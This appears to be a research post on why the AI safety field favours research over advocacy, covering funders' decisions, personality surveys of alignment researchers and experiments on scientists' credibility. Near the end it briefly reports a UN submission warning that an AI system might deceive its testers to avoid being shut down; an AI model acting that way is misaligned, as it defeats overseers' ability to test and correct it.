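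Commenters suggested other explanations. One who worked in government relations pointed to press coverage linking AI safety advocates to their donors, which may have made it riskier for prominent people to support federal policy work. Another suspected that funders with investments in AI companies, or close ties to investors, would avoid groups that wanted to slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had happened here. Such an investment doesn't always prevent a donor from supporting strict regulation, since Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the Center for AI Policy.

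Funders turn down most proposals, so eight refusals don't necessarily reflect badly on the organisation. If, for illustration, each funder refused nine out of ten applicants and decided independently, an ordinary applicant would have a 43 per cent chance of eight refusals in a row (0.9⁸). The funders here did not decide independently, since some relied on what third parties told them. One influential person's poor opinion could have lost the organisation several grants, whether or not that opinion was right.

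The case therefore shows that an active lobbying group could lose its institutional funding quickly and without a detailed explanation, but we can't tell from it whether a research group with the same management problems would have kept its money. Finding out would require comparing many applications of similar quality, including research proposals that the same funders refused.

The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It estimated that it would need about $150,000 a month to restart, with at least six months' funding in hand. Six months' funding comes to about $900,000, or about half of one per cent of Coefficient's later grant to Resolution. The field's largest funder could have kept the organisation open if it had wanted to.

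### PauseAI US and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund was more willing than most funders to support advocacy. It had backed the Center for AI Policy, Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Tallinn's stated priorities for the fund include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, all of which would probably need political action.

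The fund's structure may also help unusual applicants. According to Manifund, about 40 people each control a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants, and part-time recommenders advise on the main rounds. An applicant for a fast grant needs to convince only one of these 40 people rather than a committee.

Advocacy groups could still be disappointed. PauseAI US organises local volunteers and lobbies for a treaty banning the development of AI that matches or surpasses humans until people know how to keep it safe. It appealed for donations on Manifund under the heading "SFF main round did us dirty!" The appeal suggests that PauseAI US felt badly treated by a funder friendly to advocacy, but one applicant's view of a competitive process isn't evidence that the fund rejects protest groups in general.

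The fund's concerns have since become more explicit. In 2026 the company that organises its rounds said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. It also asked nine organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms people disputed. These organisations could not veto grants, but that year's process caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Technical papers seldom risk inflaming public debate, so a rule like this will mostly affect advocates, even if the people applying it have no preference for research.

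### Good Ventures' withdrawal

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made the final decision on most of them. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new ones soon. It did not publish a full list, but people who knew some of the affected projects said the areas included research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences, and work on wild animals and invertebrates.

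Moskovitz discussed the decision at length with critics on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought "PR risk" described his concerns too narrowly, because every grant could also cause him stress and use up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He had stopped funding areas where he felt little conviction and expected the most trouble. He suggested that research on digital minds could make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humans, though he later retracted part of that comment because readers had misunderstood it.

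Concern about reputation clearly affected funding, but it did not consistently favour research. Research on digital minds and animal welfare lost funding, while Moskovitz continued to support national political work even though he worried about retribution for it. He said he could bear this because he believed in the work. A donor like this may refuse to fund a controversial study as readily as a controversial campaign, but may fund a campaign if convinced that it matters.

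The withdrawal could still have discouraged advocacy indirectly. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for recommending grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. Campaigns are more likely than most experiments to attract criticism that a donor has to answer.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had lost some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a project's value to become less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong views about reputation. He thought this would happen because repeated disagreement with Good Ventures would strain the relationship. If so, grantmakers might come to believe sincerely that the projects Good Ventures didn't want to fund were also less useful. An outsider could not detect this by comparing their private and public opinions, because the donor's concerns about reputation would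 have shaped both.

### Muehlhauser's clarifications and the dispute over conservative grants

In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, responded to what he considered misconceptions about its grants. He wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities for a wide variety of reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. He said his colleagues sometimes thought a project was good but that another organisation should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

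He said that Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the previous year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped. These donors made their own decisions and declined most of its recommendations. Some policy groups outside the United States, for example, were better off with local funders.

Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's funding in the area had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge rather than to advocating specific interventions. He attributed this to uncertainty about how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. He also supported substantial regulation of the leading AI companies, and said that organisations funded on Open Philanthropy's recommendation regularly advocated policies that nearly all of those companies appeared to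 oppose.

Critics focused on work with American conservatives. Muehlhauser called policy work for conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, because most people in AI governance leaned left. When a reader asked why he had not mentioned Good Ventures in this context, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than a ban on anything slightly right of centre.

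The reader wanted the donors to be open about their choice, since people might plan careers around money that did not exist, but did not object to the choice itself. Habryka believed Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so other donors could not make up for its refusals. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and Habryka admitted he knew much less about governance grants.

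Later figures from Coefficient Giving suggest that Habryka's number was somewhat too high. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $1 billion, of which other donors supplied over $200 million, or about a fifth. Their contribution had more than doubled in a year while the total had grown by more than half, so their share in 2024 was probably around 15 per cent or less. These shares cover global health and other causes as well as AI. Habryka also wanted to exclude grants that donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice, which would bring the figure closer to his.

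Muehlhauser argued that projects were scarcer than money, which would make the disagreement matter less. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for good right-of-centre work on AI risk, but that his team had found only a few strong opportunities after years of searching. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its earlier choices. He also argued that its known reluctance to fund conservative projects discouraged people from starting them.

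Both could be right, because founders who expect a refusal may never write a proposal, and the funder then sees too few proposals to think its reluctance does any harm. The same could happen with advocacy in general. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited research, training, general support for organisations and other projects in policy and law. An advocacy group could have applied for general support, but the request's examples did not include advocacy.

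Muehlhauser has also given a reason for preferring quiet policy work to public campaigns. In a later comment, he called the lack of political will the greatest obstacle to reducing AI risk and encouraged people who feared the worst to say so loudly. But he thought most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the European Union's draft code of practice, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. A grantmaker who shares that view could agree with Segerie about political will and still give most of the policy money to people doing quiet policy work.

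In October 2025 Good Ventures said that it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects, case by case, as well as research on digital minds. If its earlier reluctance had kept conservative founders away, more of them should now apply. If strong proposals are still rare once founders have had time to hear of the change and prepare applications, Muehlhauser's explanation will look more plausible.

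## Personality surveys of people in AI safety

Funders who want more advocacy need people willing to do it, and some critics doubt that AI safety has many. They picture the field as full of introverts who prefer thinking to persuading. Psychologists have standard tests for introversion and for the enjoyment of thinking. The team behind the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey gave such tests to people in or near AI safety, and so did AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, in two surveys in 2024.

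Both sets of results are out of date. AI safety is several times larger than it was in 2018, and the Effective Altruism Survey has dropped its personality questions to save space. There seems to be no newer personality survey of either group.

### The 2018 survey

About 1,600 people answered at least some of the optional personality questions in 2018. They were effective altruists in general, including people who cared most about global poverty or farm animals. The results therefore describe a community that many AI safety workers came from, rather than AI safety workers specifically.

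The survey used a ten-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to new ideas and experiences, and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset). People rated their agreement with two statements per trait on a scale from 1 to 7. For extraversion, the statements described them as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet", and the second was scored in reverse. About 1,500 people answered for each trait. Their average for extraversion was 3.74, a little below the midpoint of 4.

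However, the midpoint isn't the public's average, and personality differs with age and sex. Effective altruists were younger and more often male than the public, so the survey's analysts compared them with people of the same sex and age group. Male effective altruists were less neurotic than other men, by almost 0.4 of a standard deviation among those in their twenties. Younger male and older female effective altruists were somewhat more conscientious than their peers. The analysts did not list extraversion among the differences.

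Individual extraversion scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.63. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of respondents would score 5 or more. That is several times the share of AI safety staff who work for advocacy organisations, which is roughly 7 per cent, though being outgoing doesn't make someone a good lobbyist.

The survey gives much better support to the claim that these people like thinking. It measured need for cognition with four statements, such as whether the respondent finds abstract thinking appealing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.35, and the highest answer was the most common for every statement. The analysts knew of no population norms for the trait, so they compared the results with a study that had used the same four statements, among others, in the United States and Britain. Effective altruists scored higher than both groups.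 The analysts thought the large share of men among the effective altruists explained part of the gap, but probably not all.

One of the four statements is a poor test for this community. Agreeing with it means preferring a task that is "intellectual, difficult, and important" to one that is only "somewhat important" and needs little thought. Someone who cares about doing the most good could agree just because the first task is more important.

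The scores were also so close to the maximum that a person one standard deviation above the average would get 4.96 out of 5. Even if researchers enjoyed thinking much more than campaigners did, the test would have had little room to show it. People who enjoy thinking may also enjoy persuading. A lobbyist who enjoys working out how a clause in a bill could fail might score as high as a mathematician. No question required a choice between thinking and persuading.

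### Personality and the choice of cause

If temperament drew people toward AI in particular, effective altruists who prioritized AI should differ in personality from the rest. The 2018 analysts took each person's average rating for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's survival, and subtracted their average rating for global poverty and mental health. People who leaned toward the first group of causes scored slightly lower on empathic concern and on perspective taking, which is the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. They were also slightly less inclined to search every option before choosing. These links remained after the analysts adjusted for age and sex, but they were weak.

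A student who reanalysed the data predicted that people who put AI first would be more open to new ideas than people who would give it no resources, but the prediction failed. One of the survey's analysts looked for links between the Big Five personality traits and individual causes and found mostly null results.

Lower perspective taking could be a handicap in advocacy, since a campaigner has to guess what will persuade a minister. But effective altruists as a whole scored about the same on it as American undergraduates, and its link with the cause a person favored was too weak to predict much about any individual.

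These results are evidence against the idea that effective altruists choose causes according to personality. They are weaker evidence about who becomes an effective altruist. The analysts pointed out that correlations shrink when everyone in a sample is similar, so need for cognition could attract people to the movement and still fail to predict what they do within it. They also thought a modest average difference could matter a lot if the movement appealed mainly to people at the extreme, as in the earlier example of a cutoff for research careers.

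### AE Studio's surveys

AE Studio ran two surveys and recruited almost all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible person who completed a survey, which took about 15 minutes. About 125 alignment researchers took part in one survey (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The other drew about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause but did not do technical alignment work.

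According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The gap was largest for neuroticism and smallest for extraversion. AE Studio described both groups as "fairly extraverted", which is nearly the opposite of the critics' picture. It also disagrees with the 2018 survey:

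| Trait | Average in 2018, out of 7 | 2018 survey, compared with people of the same age and sex | AE Studio's alignment researchers, compared with its population sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5.48 | No clear difference reported | Higher |
| Conscientiousness | 4.95 | Higher among younger men and older women | Higher |
| Agreeableness | 4.54 | No clear difference reported | About the same |
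| Extraversion | 3.74 | No clear difference reported | Higher |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | Lower among men | Higher |

AE Studio suggested that the results might differ because the community had changed in six years. The 2018 analysts doubted this, since the mix of ages and sexes had hardly changed. Another possible reason was that AE Studio had surveyed more active people. To test this, the 2018 analysts looked at about 250 of their own respondents who volunteered more than five hours a week. This group's extraversion score fell between those of the two surveys, with wide margins of error, but its neuroticism score was even lower than the full 2018 sample's. Greater involvement therefore doesn't explain the disagreement well.

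Different questions probably explain the gap on agreeableness. The 2018 test asked people whether they were "critical, quarrelsome", and many said yes, though they also described themselves as sympathetic and warm. AE Studio's test had no comparable item. AE Studio wondered whether effective altruists had taken "critical" to mean open-minded, but the 2018 analysts found no correlation between that answer and the answers about openness.

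The comparison groups differed too. The 2018 analysts noticed that AE Studio's "general population" seemed to consist only of people from Brazil. Brazilians may differ from a mostly English-speaking online community in how outgoing or anxious they are, or in how they use a rating scale, so AE Studio's result is weak evidence that alignment researchers are more extraverted than the people around them. The 2018 comparison is more trustworthy because it accounted for age and sex, though it measured each trait crudely, with only two statements.

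AE Studio's comparison of the alignment researchers and effective altruists it surveyed avoids this problem, because both groups took the same test at the same time. The alignment researchers were less agreeable and less conscientious. The reported statistics and sample sizes imply gaps of about a third of a standard deviation. AE Studio reported no such gap for extraversion.

A reader who quit the survey halfway expected the rest of the sample to be junior people with spare time. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed had funding for their work and that some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. About 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, though this could include leaders of two-person projects.

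It is harder to argue that the effective altruists in the sample were typical. They rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, an analyst from Rethink Priorities, which runs the Effective Altruism Survey, replied that the most involved people in its larger samples put AI risk near the top. AE Studio pointed out that the two surveys asked different questions. Either way, AE Studio's effective altruists don't represent AI safety advocates, since many of them worked on other problems.

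AE Studio also found that fewer than 15 per cent of either group had a strong taste for risk. This fits Kidd's description of cautious people who seldom start organisations. But AE Studio gave no comparable figure for the public, so the groups may be no more cautious than anyone else.

More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. That would probably take political action, yet many of those who supported it were working on something else. Temperament could explain this, or they may have believed that other people would make better lobbyists.

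### What people think their community values

AE Studio asked respondents what they valued and then what they thought their community valued. Effective altruists guessed that their community valued high intelligence about two and a half times as much as it actually did, and they underestimated how much it valued a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. Alignment researchers made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Effective altruists also overestimated how much others cared about learning research and coding, and underestimated how much they cared about learning to communicate or get on with people.

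This could push people toward research even if nobody disliked persuasion and no employer undervalued it. A newcomer who is good with people might hide it, or go elsewhere, because everyone seems to admire cleverness most. This would be easy to remedy, since it would only require telling people what their colleagues had said.

But respondents may have based their guesses on what the community does. People can sincerely say that they value collaboration and still hire the smartest candidate. Someone who knew that MATS gives soft skills little weight when selecting researchers would reasonably conclude that the field rewards intelligence most. If so, the guesses are a better guide than the stated values to what the field rewards.

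Some alignment researchers had the opposite complaint, writing in their comments that they worried the field rewards people who communicate well over people who make real progress. AE Studio used an AI model to summarise these comments and did not say how many people shared the concern.

Among research approaches, alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about testing AI systems and studying their inner workings. AE Studio suspected this was partly because progress in those areas is measurable and prestigious. It had no direct evidence of the researchers' motives, and it prefers less popular approaches itself.

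### How well personality and interests predict jobs

Research on other occupations shows how much difference temperament could plausibly make. Anni, Vainik and Mõttus analysed personality tests from 68,540 Estonian adults in *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (2024). After they allowed for age and sex, occupation accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in openness and 4 per cent in extraversion. A person's job is therefore usually a poor guide to how outgoing they are.

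Some pairs of occupations differ much more. Advertising and public relations managers had the highest average extraversion, and software developers had one of the lowest, about one standard deviation below. Even so, if scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the developer would be the more extraverted of the two about 23 per cent of the time. University teachers and research professionals were not among the ten least extraverted occupations. If AI safety researchers did prove to be introverted, it might be because many of them write software.

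Answers to single questionnaire statements often differed more between occupations than scores on the broad traits did. Occupation accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in avoiding public speaking, 8 per cent in interest in science and 6 per cent in self-reported talent for influencing people. These statements are much closer to the critics' claim than extraversion is, and neither survey of effective altruists reported anything similar.

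Reports from people who knew the participants, mostly partners and relatives, put the occupations in much the same order. Murumets (2026), in *Personality Profiles of Professions and Person-Profession Similarities*, found differences of similar size among 2,864 people in 57 occupations. Both studies tested people already in their jobs, so some of the differences may have developed at work, although Anni and colleagues cite evidence that life experiences usually change personality only modestly.

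Vocational interests, the kinds of activity people like, are more directly relevant to the choice between research and advocacy. The psychologist John Holland sorted them into six types. Investigative people like analysis and scientific thinking, while enterprising people like persuading and leading. The other types are realistic (practical and physical work), artistic, social (helping people) and conventional (organisation and detail). The claim that people in AI safety prefer thinking to persuading means, in Holland's terms, that their interests are more investigative than enterprising.

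Hanna (2018), in *How Accurate Are Interest Inventories*, combined 130 studies of how often people's test results matched the occupation or field of study they chose. They matched about 50 per cent of the time overall, but only 40 per cent when people took the test before choosing, or 46 per cent without one very large sample. Hanna and Rounds (2020) later published a version of the analysis in a leading psychology journal.

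Interests matched investigative jobs especially well. About 57 per cent of people in these jobs had matching test results, though only 5.5 per cent of American workers hold such jobs. For enterprising jobs, about 45 per cent had matching results, and 22 per cent of workers hold such jobs. Hanna used these workforce shares as the match rates expected by chance. The share of all test-takers with each interest would be a better benchmark, because the match rate is calculated among people already in a given type of job. If investigative interests are much more common than investigative jobs, Hanna's comparison overstates how well the test performs.

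Interests influence careers, but pay, advice, chance and moral conviction can also matter a lot. More than half of the people who took a test in advance made choices it did not predict. A field full of people with investigative interests would probably lean toward research, but many of them could still become lobbyists.

A Big Five test can't replace a test of interests. Anni and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the correlation between extraversion and enterprising interests at 0.27, which means the two share only about 7 per cent of their variation. Extraversion is therefore a weak guide to whether someone likes persuading people.

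Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among AE Studio's alignment researchers. In *Men and Things, Women and People*, Su, Rounds and Armstrong analysed data on 503,188 people and found that men prefer working with things and women prefer working with people, a difference of 0.93 standard deviations. An otherwise ordinary group that was 90% male would therefore lean toward things by nearly 0.4 standard deviations more than an evenly balanced group. Critics could mistake that difference for something peculiar to AI safety.

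The ratio of men to women may also have changed. Among applicants to the summer 2024 MATS programme, it was only 2.6 to one. Across two rounds of applications, interest in AI governance skewed most toward women, and interest in studying models' inner workings skewed most toward men.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare the personalities or interests of AI safety researchers with those of AI safety advocates. The 2018 results weren't split by type of work, and AE Studio had no separate group of advocates.

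A simple study would give both groups the same tests, including questions about public speaking, influencing people and enterprising interests. It would require a harder measure of need for cognition, so that scores didn't bunch at the top. It should also include software engineers, policy analysts and lobbyists who work on other issues, to separate the effects of occupation from those of the field.

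The shortage of advocates would make small differences hard to find. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 of a standard deviation, a study needs about 175 people in each group, more than twice the number of staff McAleese found in advocacy organisations. It would need fewer than 20 people in each group to detect a gap as large as the one between public relations managers and software developers.

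Testing people already in their jobs would still not show whether temperament had shaped their choices. A better study would test newcomers when they applied for an introductory course, before any fellowship or employer had selected them, and follow them for several years. It would have to keep following people who were rejected or left, since they may include those most suited to advocacy. It would also record each participant's job applications and offers, because someone who wanted to lobby but found no vacancy would otherwise look like someone who preferred research.

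The same study could measure how strong the preference is. Participants would choose between pairs of imaginary jobs, one in research and one in advocacy, with salary and contract length varied at random. Their answers would show whether those who preferred research would switch for an extra $10,000 a year or a permanent contract, or would refuse even at twice the salary.

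## What public advocacy costs an expert

An outgoing researcher who would enjoy campaigning may still avoid it for fear of damaging their reputation. The public may stop trusting them, officials may stop asking for their advice, and employers may hire someone else. Social scientists have run many experiments on how advocacy affects public trust, mostly about climate scientists, but have hardly measured its effects on access to officials or on careers.

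### Arguing for a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked about 1,200 American adults to read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. One of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the post came in six versions with different degrees of advocacy. Participants then rated Wilson's competence, integrity and goodwill.

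Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes an experiment in which a scientist named Wilson lost no credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. People trusted him less only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants. The experiment tested only Facebook posts, not newspaper articles, rallies or civil disobedience.

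Scientists who back a controversial policy don't always lose credibility. For *Controversy matters*, Beall and colleagues compared popular and controversial policies on four subjects. Scientists who backed a popular policy never lost credibility compared with scientists who only described the risks, and sometimes gained it. Those who backed a controversial policy lost credibility on flu, gained it on severe weather, and saw no difference on climate change or marijuana.

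In a Dutch experiment, readers found a professor slightly more credible when he advocated action. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which the professor told everyone to get rid of their tiles. Readers rated the advocate higher mainly because he seemed more sensitive. He also mentioned that he had removed his own tiles, so readers may have responded to that personal detail rather than to the advocacy. People who were less worried about climate change tended to rate the advocate slightly lower than the neutral professor.

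Garden plants are an uncontroversial topic. A call to halt the development of advanced AI is more like a call for nuclear power, because a halt would impose large costs on powerful industries and many people would object. The mixed results on controversial policies are therefore a better guide to what an AI researcher could expect.

### Rallies and arrests

Protest seems to damage an expert's credibility more than argument does, especially if the police get involved. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed 491 Americans two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and shared findings with the media. People rated the activist as less competent (5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.65) but agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally.

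A second experiment, with 636 people, compared two scientists, one who had been arrested for blocking a train and one who taught and organised lectures. On average, people rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10 and the other's at 8.15. They also reported less trust in other scientists who worked on the arrested scientist's subject.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) found that a scientist joining or endorsing a protest did not reduce trust in environmental scientists generally. They gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist joined the protest in one version, endorsed it in another and did not appear in a third. People seemed to trust the scientist who joined at least as much as the one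 who only endorsed the protest, though the evidence for this was weak.

The two teams made different comparisons, which may explain much of the disagreement. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who protested with one who supported the protest from home, so both had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared a scientist who protested with one who did not. They also showed each participant both scientists, which makes the contrast more obvious than it would be to someone reading about one scientist in the news.

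These experiments also found little benefit from speaking out. Dablander and colleagues found that the scientist's involvement did not increase donations to environmental groups or opposition to drilling. The Dutch readers did not feel more called to act when the professor urged them to remove their tiles. But participants read one short text, while a real campaign may reach the same person dozens of times.

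### Taking a party's side

Experts lose much more trust when they back a candidate. In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (Zhang 2023, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*).

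Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, 37 per cent of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and the endorsement had no clear effect on anyone's opinion of either candidate.

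Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of it. A research institute with a neutral image may therefore lose more trust from an unexpected political statement than a group that has always campaigned.

Individual academics can also lose credibility by making political statements. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, analysed Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists and found that many expressed political views. They then showed invented profiles of academics with different political leanings to about 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. People found politically neutral academics the most credible. Stronger political posts reduced credibility more, especially among people on the other side.

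The table below expresses each change in standard deviations to make the experiments comparable. The first figure is a rough calculation from van Sebille and colleagues' statistical test.

| What the expert did | Change in trust in the expert | Change in trust in other scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Urged people to replace garden tiles (van Sebille and colleagues) | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Attended rallies and wrote to politicians (Thürmer and colleagues) | −0.15 | Not measured |
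| Blocked a train and was arrested (Thürmer and colleagues) | −0.54 to −0.63 | −0.25 |
| Endorsed Biden, as rated by Trump supporters (Zhang) | −0.63 to −0.85 | −0.13 to −0.16 |
| Endorsed Biden, as rated by Biden supporters (Zhang) | +0.05 to +0.11 | No clear change |

The last column is relevant to the merit explanation. If one scientist's arrest or endorsement makes people trust other scientists less, researchers who stay out of politics may be protecting their colleagues as well as their own careers. The harm to other scientists is smaller than the harm to the expert, but it affects many more people.

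Experts can't always avoid a political label by sticking to facts. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions of scientists* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to assign a scientist to a political camp if the scientist described the risks of a politically divisive issue, though they still saw most scientists as moderate. If one party took up AI risk as a cause, researchers who only published on it could lose some of the other party's trust.

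By mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, according to a count that Segerie, the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites in the comments on *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Warning about AI therefore doesn't yet identify someone with either party, although Segerie thinks AI policy is already partisan. Endorsing candidates might identify someone with a party. According to one commenter, many AI safety supporters endorsed Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York after getting an AI safety bill through the state legislature.

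### Would AI researchers pay the same price?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people trust AI researchers less when those researchers warn about AI or campaign for a law. The closest is a 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, which a policy advocate described in the discussion of Segerie's post. About 3,500 people read about one or more of eleven harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. The trial tested messages, so it doesn't show how delivering them affects a person's reputation.

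The climate results may not carry over well to AI, because few people suspect climate scientists of exaggerating a danger to sell a product. An AI researcher at a company may face that suspicion after any warning. Segerie says that when he discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with ministers' advisers, they asked whether it was just hype. A company researcher might gain credibility by supporting a law that would cost the company money. An independent researcher would face less suspicion, so campaigning would add less to their credibility.

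*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, found no consistent evidence that speaking out either strengthens or weakens climate scientists' credibility and public trust in them, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. The effects varied with the context, so the findings may not apply to AI.

### What scientists say holds them back

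Fear could keep experts quiet even if the public would hardly punish them. Dablander and a larger team surveyed 9,220 scientists in 115 countries for *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024). They wanted to know why more scientists did not take part in climate advocacy and protest, and they offered recommendations for increasing participation. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements* gives the shares who had taken part and who were willing to:

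| Activity | Had done it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 29% | 58% |
| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

Dablander and colleagues proposed that scientists must first become willing to act and then find a way to do it. Fear of losing credibility is an obstacle to the first step, along with fear of reprisals, doubts about whether advocacy works, and not identifying with activists. Lack of time or opportunities and not knowing any groups are obstacles to the second.

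The team's summaries differ on how lack of skill holds scientists back. Their conference abstract, *Going Beyond Research*, lists it among the things that make scientists unwilling, whereas the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024) lists it among the obstacles for scientists who are already willing. This may be because some people who think they would be bad at advocacy decide not to try, while others would like to try but never feel ready.

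In this model, neither fear of lost credibility nor lack of time ranks above the other, because they mostly stop different people. Assuming that everyone who had already done advocacy was willing to do it, another 29 per cent of the scientists were willing but had not acted, and 42 per cent were unwilling. Reassurance about credibility could help only with the unwilling, many of whom had other objections. The scientists who were willing but had not acted needed time, a group to join or an invitation.

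Other surveys suggest that lack of time is the more common complaint. *Actions speak louder than words* reports that a majority of almost 2,000 British academics said it held them back. In another survey, which Thürmer and colleagues cite, about a tenth of scientists worried that joining protests might conflict with their role, for example by making them seem less objective.

However, people don't always report their reasons accurately. A lack of time is easier to admit than fear of what a head of department would say, and a scientist who finds rallies embarrassing may prefer to talk about protecting the credibility of science. An employer could test whether time is the real obstacle by offering staff a paid day a month for advocacy and seeing how many take it.

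The survey suggests that AI safety may lean toward research partly because some researchers who are willing to lobby don't know any lobbyists, which has little to do with reputation. An invitation from a campaign group might be enough to get them involved.

### Silence about extinction

Segerie believes that many AI safety organisations censor themselves. He writes that almost all the think tanks whose staff freely discuss extinction risk with him are much vaguer in public. His main example is a joint submission that about ten civil society organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had already signed a public call for "red lines", or firm limits on what AI systems may do.

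The submission named no specific risks, not even cyberattacks. Its drafters meant it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about a particular risk would dismiss the whole letter. Segerie spent two weeks arguing that it should name the risks. CeSIA then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming them. He calls the other organisations thoughtful and their choice defensible.

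Segerie's own organisation, CeSIA, has made similar choices. He now thinks it was wrong to remove the page about risks from its website, even though the site looks more institutional without it. One reader urged him to restore the page, because an official who had heard about extinction from Segerie might check the site, find nothing about it and conclude that the danger wasn't real. Segerie replied that nearly all of CeSIA's influence comes from its other work and that restoring the material wasn't a priority. The reader also quoted the site's summary of CeSIA's submission to the United Nations, which listed biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and child safety but did not mention loss of control.

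This is credible evidence that some organisations say less in public than they believe, partly because Segerie admits to doing it himself. It is weaker evidence of how many do so, because he names few of them and outsiders can't check private conversations. He also has an interest in showing that the field is too timid.

Advocates may leave out extinction because other arguments are more persuasive, rather than out of fear. If the Social Change Lab trial is right, talking about AI in warfare may raise more concern about extinction than talking about extinction itself. In the discussion of Segerie's post, a reader who works around politics said they had never seen anyone persuade a political operator with an argument about superintelligence, but had convinced one by describing terrorists who use AI to make a virus. An organisation's documents therefore can't establish whether it leaves out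 extinction to protect its reputation or because it has chosen its best argument.

### The 1,534 submissions

Segerie's search of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance covered more than the word "takeover". His team matched exact words and phrases:

| Term or subject | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
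| "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

The commenter who counted the submissions again objected that an organisation can describe a takeover without using the word. The commenter found 108 submissions (7 per cent) that raised loss of control or something similar. They included one from the African Union, which warned that an AI system might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down, and one from South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

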